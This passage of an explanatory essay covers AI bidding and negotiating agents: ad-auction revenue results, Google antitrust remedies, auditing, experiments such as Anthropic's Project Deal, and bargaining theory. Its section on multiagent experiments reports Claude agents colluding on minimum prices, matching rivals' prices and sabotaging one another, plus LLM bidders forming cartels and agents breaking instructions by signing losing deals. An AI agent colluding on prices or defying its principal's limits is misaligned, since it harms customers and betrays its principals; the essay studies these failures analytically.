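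First-price auctions also bring in $6 here when each agent uses a single multiplier of at most 1. The first agent scales its $10 down to the $6 it can afford, and the second bids $4. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that in equilibrium such auctions always earn at least half of what separate prices could.

This follows from the rules of the equilibrium. Advertisers who spend their entire budgets in it could not pay more under separate prices, so together they could pay at most what the platform already collects. An advertiser with money left over is already bidding her full value, so the single price of each item on sale is at least what the item is worth to her. She would therefore pay no more for any share of the views under separate prices than that share costs at the single price. All the shares together cost exactly what the platform collects, so these advertisers could add at most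 that amount again.

If campaigns start on different days and the platform computes a new equilibrium each day from the remaining budgets, the guarantee drops to a quarter. Unless P = NP, no fast method of setting single prices can guarantee more than 854/855 of the highest revenue such prices could earn in every market.

The guarantee protects the seller, but this kind of auction also benefits advertisers, because at the equilibrium prices each one gets the views that bring her the most profit within her budget. A platform that gave up separate prices would therefore treat advertisers better and lose at most half of its revenue, or about a fifth in the example. The result assumes that advertisers state their true values and budgets, and it doesn't cover return targets.

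### An auctioneer that can change its rules

An advertiser who states her true values gives the seller the numbers it needs to set her minimum prices. In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), who both work at Google, examine what a profit-minded advertiser should do if she doesn't trust the seller not to use her values this way.

In the model, the auctioneer first announces a second-price auction with a minimum price. The advertiser then tells the agent either the most she will pay for any one sale, which the agent bids every time, or a target for the average cost per sale. After she chooses, the auctioneer may change the minimum price before running the auction.

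In the simplest version, there is one advertiser, and the publisher of each slot sets a price floor. Suppose each sale is worth $10 to the advertiser and the floors are spread evenly from $0 to $20, with ten possible sales for every dollar of that range.

| What she enters | Minimum price the auctioneer then chooses | Sales | Payment | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $10 for any sale | $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $0 |
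| At most $5 for any sale | $5 | 50 | $250 | $250 |
| An average of $5 per sale | None | 100 | $500 | $500 |
| An average of $10 per sale | None | 200 | $2,000 | $0 |

If a bidder enters her maximum into the auctioneer's bidding agent, the auctioneer raises the minimum price to match it, and she pays her full bid for everything she wins. This turns the second-price auction into a first-price auction, so she protects herself by entering $5 instead of $10 and loses half her sales.

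With an average of $5, the auctioneer earns $5 for each sale, so it can earn more only by selling the advertiser more. A minimum price of $3 would reduce its revenue. The cheapest 30 sales would then cost $3 each, leaving the agent less money for more expensive ones, so the agent would have to stop at a price of $9 instead of $10 and would buy 90 sales for $450. The auctioneer therefore earns the most with no minimum price, and the advertiser gets the same result as if she had entered $10 and the auctioneer had announced no minimum price and kept its word.

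Mehta and Perlroth proved that she also prefers the target when she has competitors, provided the auctioneer can set a separate minimum price for each slot and bidder. Their proof assumes that rivals never bid more than a sale is worth to them, but the value maximisers in earlier examples often do.

In the table the auctioneer also gains, collecting $500 instead of $250, but whether it gains depends on the market. Suppose no slot costs less than $1, half cost at most $2 and 90% cost at most $10, with ever fewer at higher prices. If a sale is worth $100 to the advertiser, the auctioneer earns about $9 per available sale when she enters a maximum and only $4.60 when she enters a target, so it would rather not offer targets.

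The model gives a second explanation for why return targets are popular. A firm may use one because it wants volume, or because it wants profit and distrusts the auctioneer. The firm's choice depends only on what it believes, so even an auctioneer that always keeps its word can gain by offering targets to sceptical customers.

A target is only a limited defence, though. The last row of the table shows the cost of entering $10, the true value of a sale, when the right figure was $5. To find the right figure, she has to know how prices are spread, and she also has to trust the platform's count of sales. Mehta and Perlroth add that their game is played only once. In a continuing market, experiments by advertisers and outside audits can give the auctioneer reasons to keep to its announced rules.

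### What courts and regulators have found

Court cases on this question have mostly concerned Google. In the US search case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in August 2024 that Google had used its monopoly to charge more for text ads in search results than a competitive market would have allowed. Israel quotes the relevant passages in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. The court also found that Google had made the product worse for advertisers, who received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching. When prices rise in this way, a bidding agent with a return target can buy less and still meet the target, so the advertiser may not notice the increase. In September 2025 the court declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December dealt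 with the details of the final judgment.

The ad-tech case concerns display ads on ordinary websites. PPC Land (2026) reports that in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publisher ad servers, the software publishers use to manage their ad space. She rejected a claim about advertiser ad networks, on the buying side, for lack of evidence. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists "first look" and "last look" among the policies behind the ruling. First look let Google's exchange, AdX, buy a slot before other exchanges could bid. Last look let it see the best rival bid before making its own. This is close to the situation Mehta and Perlroth describe, since the company running the auction could act on bids that others had already made.

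The Department of Justice wanted Google to sell AdX. The Department of Justice (2025) argued in its brief that the root of the problem was Google's common control of its ad server, its exchange and its buying tool AdWords (now Google Ads). On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order a sale. She ordered Google to open its products to rivals and prohibited first look and last look. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years. Google also promised that AdWords would not discriminate in its bidding and agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Later that month, Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the department might still appeal.

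The rule on AdWords applies directly to bidding agents. As Montoya describes it, AdWords may not steer bids to Google's own exchange and ad server unless doing so follows advertisers' instructions to meet return goals. Many advertisers set such goals, so the exception could cover much of the bidding, and someone will have to check whether a bid went to Google because of the advertiser's goal or Google's own interest. The order does not require DV360, the buying tool for large advertisers, to share data or work with rival products.

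The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in ad tech from 2014 to 2025. The Commission's decision also describes Project Poirot, a Google programme from 2017. The ad exchange Index Exchange alleges in a private lawsuit that, under this programme, Google's ad-buying tool DV360 cut bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while bidding full price through Google's own exchange, AdX. In a separate lawsuit, the ad company Teads alleges that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more ad views between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid on all exchanges as its competitors do. No court has ruled on these figures.

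If the allegations are true, advertisers may have missed cheaper slots elsewhere. But lower bids alone don't prove disloyalty, because a faithful agent would also bid less on an exchange where winners pay their own bids. Judging the agent's loyalty would require evidence of whether the cuts depended on each exchange's payment rule or on who owned it. The findings above don't include any case of an agent exceeding a budget or missing a target that its advertiser had stated.

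Google denies that a breakup is needed. It told the Virginia court that it could put new rules of conduct into effect within 12 to 18 months. It welcomed the refusal to split up tools that it said help small businesses find customers. In November 2025 it offered commitments in Europe similar to the American remedies, and in January 2026 it asked for the Commission's decision to be annulled.

### What an auditor would have to see

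To explain the shop's $9.60 bill, an auditor would need every bid and minimum price in the auction, and the time each was entered. That record would show whether the price came from a rival, the platform or the shop's own agent.

The auditor could then rerun the campaign's auctions with different bids for the shop, keeping the rivals' bids fixed. If they would have won the shop more value within its limits, its agent served it badly. B's agent passes this test in the $11 equilibrium, and so does advertiser 1's agent in the bad equilibrium of the four-slot example.

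But the test takes the minimum prices and predicted values as given, so an agent can pass it while the platform cheats. To check the minimum prices, the auditor would have to change the shop's instruction, rerun the platform's pricing software and see whether the minimum price changes. To check the predictions, the auditor would compare them with actual sales and, where possible, with experiments, looking for errors that favour the slots on which the platform earns most. Google's promised disclosure of how its auctions work would help with checking the pricing rules, but the auditor would still need the bids themselves.

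The hardest case is a platform that supplies both shops' agents and chooses their starting multipliers. Both agents pass all these tests at multipliers of 1.1, where the platform collects $13.20, and at 1.6, where it collects $19.20. To learn whether the shops were unlucky or the platform picked the equilibrium, the auditor would need the platform's internal records of how its engineers chose the settings, including any alternatives they tried and the revenue from each.

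## What experiments with AI negotiators have found

Researchers who test AI negotiators set up both sides and keep every message, so they have the kind of records that an auditor of an ad auction would need but only the platform holds. They can also run the same market again with different agents.

These negotiators are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each receives its principal's wishes in ordinary words and exchanges offers with other agents until they agree or give up. Such an agent needs to know its principal's reservation price, the worst price the principal would still accept. Suppose a seller would take as little as $40 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay as much as $70. A sale at any price in between creates $30 of gains, and the price determines how the two share them. At $65, the seller gets $25 and the buyer gets $5. If the agents fail to agree, the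 $30 is lost. At $80, the buyer would be worse off than if she had bought nothing. The sale may be a mistake at any price if the buyer's agent never learned that the buyer wanted a bicycle for a child.

### A marketplace run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the AI company let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employee volunteers. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and for how much, what they wanted to buy, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic put the answers into that agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting the employees again. Each employee had a budget of $100 and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

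Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants learned only after a final survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and they exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

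Many items sold in more than one copy of the market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's and buyer's advantages nearly cancel, and the price rises by 23 cents. As far as prices go, a better agent mostly takes money from the other agent's principal. The average participant made five or six deals in the real market, so at these rates a weaker agent would have cost her about $14 in the week.

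Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. This doesn't prove that Haiku agents wasted value, because when two people want the same item, a deal for one means the other misses out. Anthropic warns that the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus agents found better opportunities, the price comparison may overstate what they gained by bargaining.

The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when they ranked everything they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. With so few people, 20 would have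 had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

These participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, so they could have compared prices, but they had little reason to with a few dollars at stake. Someone who uses a negotiating agent outside an experiment sees only one result, and $38 for a broken bike looks reasonable if you don't know that another agent would have got $65.

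### What people told their agents

Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Items from the aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell.

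The agents did act on their instructions. One participant asked his agent to write like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing and counteroffer. The style changed what the agents wrote but apparently not the prices they got. However, participants chose their own styles, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways, and a group of 69 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

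Other research suggests that instructions matter more than Anthropic's result implies. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote its instructions. They found that differences between these people carried over into the outcomes and were even amplified, according to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this finding is in some tension with its own, and adds that people's demographic characteristics and ways of prompting both affected how well their agents did. Liang and Xu also mention an open competition with 182,812 negotiations between AI agents, in which the strategy in the instructions again had a large effect.

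A likely explanation is that people in these studies wrote their own instructions, whereas in Project Deal, Claude asked everyone much the same questions and Anthropic turned the answers into prompts. That process may have removed most of the difference between people who explain themselves well and people who don't. Without it, two principals with the same model and the same wishes could get quite different deals. The one who wrote better instructions would do better financially, even if both agents followed their instructions faithfully.

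### Wishes the agent never heard

One participant in Project Deal came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had judged his taste very well, but a short interview hadn't covered what he owned. The record of the deal would not have revealed the mistake, since the agents had agreed on a price and the seller had sold the snowboard.

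Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much agents miss about what people want. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After a five-minute chat about what they liked to read, each sent a Claude agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order. The typical agent therefore got about 27 of the 45 pairs right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

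Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for trading. Suppose two agents each think their person would prefer the book the other one holds, and each has a 61% chance of being right. Both agents would report the swap as a success, but if their mistakes are unrelated, it would please both people 37% of the time and neither 15% of the time.

The agents traded well given what they knew, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to missing information about the participants. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But a more capable model can still bargain skilfully for something its person doesn't want, such as a book they won't read.

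Both projects used Anthropic's own staff and goods of little value. People might explain what they want more carefully to an agent buying a car, and they would probably want to approve the purchase. The models used in Project Deal have since been replaced. Newer models may ask better questions, but no model can take a second snowboard into account if nobody mentions it.

### Slow deals and losing deals

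The value that agents lose is hard to measure without knowing exactly what a deal is worth to the people involved, so Liang and Xu gave each agent a formula for its principal's profit. In their experiment, a seller and a buyer negotiate the order quantity and the total price. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages 80 units if the buyer's market is strong and 40 if it is weak, and only the buyer's agent knows which.

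In a strong market, the best order is 80 units. Demand varies, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them for $4,561. Making all 80 costs the seller $2,400, which leaves $2,161 for the two sides to share, and a payment of $3,480 would split it almost equally. In a weak market, the buyer under the same contract would sell only about 40 units for $2,400 and lose $1,080. The seller would gain the same amount, so the two sides together would gain nothing.

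Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a theoretical equilibrium in which both sides bargain as well as they can given what they know and draw the right conclusions from each other's offers. In the main tests, the agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available value. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

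The loss from these extra rounds depends on how much each side's profit shrinks per round, which the researchers told the agents. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, $100 agreed in the first round is worth $90 in the second and $81 in the third. With discount factors from 0.9 to 0.4, the agents kept 66% of the available value after discounting, compared with 96% in equilibrium. But a round between two AI agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu present the discounted figure as a stress test. For a firm whose agents settle in a minute, the undiscounted figure of 95.4% is more relevant. The lower figure becomes relevant if a manager has to approve every offer.

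Some agents also signed contracts that were worse than no deal, although they had been told not to. One side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations between the oldest and weakest models. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the best. Unlike the bidding agents in earlier sections, these agents weren't faithful, because they broke an explicit instruction. Their mistakes are also easier to prevent, since a few lines of ordinary software can calculate the profit before anyone signs. Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for weaker models.

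The best models captured 98.9% of the value and the weakest 91.0%, but how they divided it depended more on which company had made the model. When copies of one model played both sides, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model was a poor choice for sellers, because it kept only 27% of the value in that role against the best models from the other two companies, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. On the strong-market contract above, those shares would be worth $583 and $1,037.

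This qualifies the lesson of Project Deal, which compared two models from the same company. Liang and Xu also found that the stronger model in a family had an advantage. When they replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the buyer and kept the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Qwen's best model had high general test scores, and a seller who picked it for those scores would have lost about a fifth of the contract's value compared with a seller who used Gemini.

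The two discount factors in the prompt influenced the division even more, explaining 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the experiment's design produced. A firm can enter any figure for its agent's patience, regardless of its actual loss from delay, just as firm 1 in the Cournot example entered a false production cost. Liang and Xu treat this as a legitimate design choice and find that the best figure depends on the model and on which side it represents. However, they told both agents both discount factors. A firm that secretly changed its agent's figure might gain less, because the other agent could respond only to how the first one bargained.

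### When agents know each other's limits

A buyer's agent that may spend up to $1,000 needs to know that limit, but a seller's agent that learned it could ask for $999. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents receive such information about each other. The experiments used ten models, including recent ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In most tests, copies of the same model played every role, each instructed to maximise its own gain.

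The largest losses came in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers all name prices at the same time. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit and could name only one price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded, at the midpoint of their two prices, only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Under what the researchers call coarse information, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. Under full information, it also knew everyone's exact value or cost.

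An invented market shows how the extra knowledge can do harm.

| Pair | Value to buyer | Cost to seller | Possible gain | Cautious bid and ask | Greedier bid and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $20 | $80 | $95 and $25 | $75 and $45 |
| 2 | $80 | $40 | $40 | $75 and $45 | $55 and $60 |
| 3 | $60 | $50 | $10 | $56 and $54 | $52 and $62 |

With the cautious prices, all three pairs trade and gain $130 in total. With the greedier prices, only the first pair trades, and the total is $80, or 62% of what was possible. In the second pair, the seller asked $60 for something worth $80 to the buyer, and the buyer offered $55 for something that cost the seller $40. Either could have gained by accepting the other's price, but the rules did not let them reply.

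In the experiment, full information cut the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and those of xAI's Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4% to 62.1%. GPT-5.1 agents fell from 98.9% to 91.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents only from 93.6% to 92.0%. The agents still sorted themselves into the right pairs. If every profitable pair formed by the Opus or Grok agents had traded, they would have collected more than 99% of the possible gains. Pairs failed to trade because their prices were too far apart. With full information, sellers asked for more above their costs with all ten models, and buyers offered less relative to their values with nine. The harm was most consistent in markets where even the least profitable pair worth matching had a lot to gain. There, agents using nine of the models completed fewer trades, and agents using the tenth completed the same number.

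In the invented market, the agents could have avoided the loss by all naming $55, an equilibrium in which all three pairs trade. But $51 or $59 would have worked equally well, and the buyers would prefer $51 and the sellers $59. Bidding agents in ad auctions can gradually find a price over thousands of auctions, but these agents had only one attempt. A daily double auction might recover many of the lost trades.

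Full information did less damage when the agents could talk. In another test, two agents exchanged up to eight messages about swapping two kinds of goods, and knowing the other side's exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. It also shifted some of the gains from one agent to the other. In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, the second gained 11.1 percentage points and the first lost 22.5, so the first agent's principal lost about two dollars for every dollar the second's gained. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found better swaps with full information, which raised its total gains from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, good swaps were much harder to find, and full information raised the gains for nine of the ten models. Full information also produced nearly the best possible result when a neutral AI mediator proposed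 the swaps.

When the agents bargained over the price of a single good, full information often led to more agreements but worse terms for one side. With four messages, it raised the agreement rate of GPT-5.1's agents from 70% to 93.3%, but lowered their average balance score from 0.84 to 0.24. An equal split scores 1 on this measure, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a 94–6 split scores about 0.24. The first agent to speak usually got the larger share. With only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did.

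An agent that accepted 0.4% could be perfectly faithful, because it was told to maximise its own gain and a few cents are better than nothing. Many people would rather lose a few cents than accept such an offer, but nobody had told the agent that fairness mattered. Longer conversations made the outcomes more balanced for most models. The balance score for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception, and its sellers still took 98.7% when they spoke first.

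The agents also made plain mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew only its own side's value, and in 5.6% when it also knew whether a profitable price existed. The error that Liang and Xu found in old models still occurs in newer ones.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models, because copies of one model might behave alike in ways that real counterparts would not. They tested all six pairings of four models in the double auctions, and full information lowered the gains in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. However, the goods were imaginary, and the researchers chose the markets to bring out particular conflicts. Their margins of error account for differences between markets, but not for how much a model's answers would vary if it faced the same market again. The results are strong evidence that exact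 information can hurt, but they don't show how much it would lower gains in an ordinary market.

### Profits a principal might refuse

Agents in the double auctions lost value by demanding too much from each other, but agents that sell the same thing can fail their principals by agreeing not to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded, sabotaged one another and failed to coordinate. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), a trade-press account, describes the pricing tests. Anthropic gave the agents a private message channel and the goal of making a profit, and they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round they had explicitly agreed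 on minimum prices.

After Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using only the public listings. Machine also reports that agents built on the same model often make very similar choices when they have similar instructions. This might make matching easier for firms that buy their agents from the same company, since each agent's rival would be unusually predictable.

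*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, an online forum post, describes similar behaviour among bidders. In a simulated eight-round auction, language models that could message each other formed cartels and enforced agreed prices, although their instructions did not suggest it. The post is weaker evidence than a larger study, but it supports Anthropic's result in a different kind of market.

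In the Cournot example, the two firms' customers would pay for such an agreement. If the firms' agents knew the true costs but agreed to make 125 units each instead of competing, the price would rise from 66.7 to 75 cents and each firm would earn $31.25 instead of $27.78. The firms would gain $6.94 between them, while their customers would lose $24.31. Most of the customers' loss would not go to the firms, because it comes from units the firms no longer make but people would have bought at a price above cost.

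Both agents did well on profit, but many owners would refuse the extra $3.47, because they don't want to cheat their customers or because competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices. An agent trained to be loyal only to its principal's profits would have no reason to object. The owner could rule out the messages in the first test by forbidding her agent to discuss prices with rivals. The behaviour in the second test is harder to forbid, because shops check each other's public prices every day and she may well want her agent to do the same. Her sales report would show a good month, so she would have little reason to ask how the agent had set its prices.

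## Does the lesson carry over from auctions to negotiation?

The shop owner with the good month, like the advertiser that missed a slot it could have afforded, had a faithful agent and a report with no sign of trouble. But the theorems about ad auctions concern agents that bid under fixed payment rules, and negotiating agents work quite differently. The reasoning behind the theorems has to hold up without them. Applied to negotiation, it goes like this:

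1. A negotiating agent pursues the goal and limits its principal stated, which only stand in for her interests.
2. The agents it deals with adapt to what it does.
3. The result therefore depends on the instructions of all the principals together.
4. Each principal sees her own result but not the results she could have had.
5. So making every agent faithful does not ensure results that the principals would accept.

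The conclusion is only that faithful agents don't guarantee good outcomes for their principals, so one counterexample is enough to establish it. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved that one exists. They separate problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents do badly together. Poor cooperation alone can make the principals worse off by any amount, even if each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and responds perfectly to the other agent, and the game has only one equilibrium.

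Suppose two firms each hold data that would be worth $1,000 to the other and cost $1 to send. If each firm's agent decides alone, neither sends anything, because sending costs its firm $1 and brings nothing in return. Each firm forgoes $999. But negotiators could avoid this loss by signing a contract to swap the data. An argument about negotiation therefore has to show that failures remain even when agents can talk and make binding deals.

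### What agents know and how they respond

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect unstated and misread wishes to cause more trouble when a principal cares about more things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and the resale value, and may not know how to weigh these until she sees a particular house.

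An agent that speaks ordinary language could close much of this gap, since it can ask questions and notice patterns. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting assistant that infers from a buyer's choices, without being told, that she likes parks and large windows. Such agents would weaken the argument wherever people's wishes are complicated. But some failures don't depend on unstated wishes. For example, both principals in the bargaining case below want only money.

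For the lesson to carry over, the other side also has to adapt. A shop with fixed prices doesn't, so an agent that buys there only needs to search well. Negotiating agents adapt, though not always to their principals' advantage. In the tests described in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), sellers' agents moved their offers towards what they inferred the buyer wanted, while buyers' agents moved theirs away from what they inferred the seller wanted. When agents conceded something, they usually got nothing in return on the points that mattered most to their own side.

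The argument requires only that agents respond to what the other side does, so it can apply even if such clumsy agents are hardly strategic opponents. If an agent gives way under pressure, every principal on the other side has a reason to tell her own agent to push.

Pushing hard does seem to help in negotiation. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five language models from 2025 bargained with each other and with copies of themselves in 15,000 negotiations over 600 listings. The seller that got the largest share of the gains also made the most deals. It opened far above its cost and then came down gradually. A cautious buyer that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

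That doesn't make pushing hard the best instruction in every market. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) proves that, in a market where several agents trade goods, no strategy is best against everything the others might do. A generous offer may be the only way to get a deal from one counterpart but waste money with another. The tough seller in the tournament may have done well partly because the agents it met were willing to give way. If every principal told her agent to be tough, fewer agents would give way.

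### Two agents that split the difference

A seller would accept as little as $40 for a desk that is worth $60 to a buyer. Each tells their own agent a reservation price. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, the agents trade at the price halfway between them. Both principals have approved this rule, and the agents follow it exactly. Suppose each principal can either tell the truth or misstate their reservation price by $15 in their own favor.

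| Seller enters | Buyer enters | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (the truth) | $60 (the truth) | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $55 | $60 | $57.50 | $17.50 | $2.50 |
| $40 | $45 | $42.50 | $2.50 | $17.50 |
| $55 | $45 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

Both principals telling the truth is not an equilibrium, because either could raise her gain from $10 to $17.50 by exaggerating. There are two lopsided equilibria, in which one principal exaggerates and the other tells the truth. The truthful one gains only $2.50, but she would gain nothing if she exaggerated too. Each principal prefers the equilibrium in which she is the one who exaggerates, and nothing in the situation determines which one they will reach.

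In a third equilibrium, each principal exaggerates with probability p. She is willing to leave her choice to chance only if both instructions earn her the same on average:

10(1 − p) + 2.5p = 17.5(1 − p).

The left side is her average gain from telling the truth, and the right side is her average gain from exaggerating. They are equal when p is 3/4. Both principals then exaggerate in 9/16 of negotiations, so trade fails 56% of the time. Each principal expects $4.375, less than half of what each would get if both told the truth. As in the four-slot and Cournot examples, a principal can gain by misleading an agent that works properly, but here the lies can prevent the trade.

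Allowing only one size of lie makes the problem look worse than it is. If the principals can enter any figure, both may enter $50, and then neither gains by changing it, because demanding a cent more would lose the deal. The same is true if both enter $42 or both enter $58. Even if the seller enters $80 and the buyer $20, neither gains by changing their figure alone, since neither could then get a deal without taking a loss. A custom of splitting evenly might lead both to $50, but only if each knows roughly where the middle is.

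### When each side knows only its own limit

In most negotiations, neither side knows the other's limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied the split-the-difference rule for buyers and sellers in this position. Suppose each side thinks that the other's limit is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. In the equilibrium they found, the two sides name these prices:

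seller's price = $25 + ⅔ × cost

buyer's price = $8.33 + ⅔ × value.

If the seller asks for one dollar more, the price rises by 50 cents in every deal that still goes through, but the seller loses deals with buyers whose offers fall between the old asking price and the new one. For a seller with a cost of $40, the expected gain and loss balance at an asking price of $51.67. A buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade, although both bargained as well as they could and a trade would have given them $20 to share.

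In this equilibrium, a sale takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. That rules out 44% of the pairs that could gain from trading. Those pairs have the least to gain, so the loss is only about 16% of the possible value.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure produces higher average gains in this example, whether the parties name a price once or haggle for a week. Haggling may only change the form of the loss. In the model from *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a buyer and a seller exchange offers over time. Each offer reveals something about the limit of the party making it, and both sides lose from delay.

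Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved the general theorem that no procedure can bring about every trade that would benefit both sides if each side's limit may lie anywhere within some range, the two ranges overlap, either party may walk away, and no outsider contributes money. A seller with a cost of $40 can always behave like one with a cost of $50, so a procedure that acts on her true cost must leave her at least as much as she could get by pretending. The same goes for the buyer. With limits between $0 and $100, a procedure that brought about every beneficial trade would have to leave the two sides with gains totaling twice the value that trade creates. An outsider would have to pay in an average of $16.67 per negotiation to cover the difference.

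In the desk example, the trade failed because the principals lied to their agents. An agent can be designed so that nobody has a reason to lie to it, but the sale to the $60 buyer would still fail. If the seller enters her true cost of $40 and the agent works out that it should ask for $51.67, she can't do better by lying. This is an application of the revelation principle, by which honest reports to a suitable mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that failed trades like this one come from incentives and not from a lack of skill, so general advances in AI may not remove them.

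The theorem has exceptions. In one that Myerson and Satterthwaite give, the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3. Trade is worthwhile only when the cost is $1 and the value is $3, and a fixed price of $2 always produces that trade. A fixed price of $50 would also work for the desk if both sides knew that the cost was at most $45 and the value at least $55. The loss arises when the parties are truly unsure whether they can both gain from a trade.

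Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that if the buyer's and seller's limits are independent, the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and in the worst cases barely more than half. This is weaker than the one-half guarantee in ad auctions, which holds even in the worst equilibrium, because it covers only the best procedure. That procedure depends on the market, and two agents may get nothing if they use a poor one or if each names a price the other could never accept.

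Dealing with more people is the best hope of avoiding the loss. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* notes that many researchers have shown that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to hold many negotiations at once. If the seller with the $40 cost has one possible buyer and can name one final price, her best choice is $70, and 30% of the time she fails to sell to a buyer who values the desk at more than her cost. If ten buyers compete in a second-price auction, $70 is still her best minimum price, but the chance of missing such a sale falls to about 3%. Having more people to deal with helps where one buyer or seller is as good as another, but it does little for a landlord and a sitting tenant, or for a factory and the only supplier of a part.

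### What a principal can see afterwards

A principal usually sees more of a negotiation than an advertiser sees of an auction. She can read the messages, compare her price with what others paid, and notice when there was no deal. But she still can't see the other side's true limit. If the seller gets $42.50 for the desk, she knows that her agent beat her minimum and that the buyer's agent would go no higher than $45, but she has no way to learn that the desk was worth $60 to the buyer.

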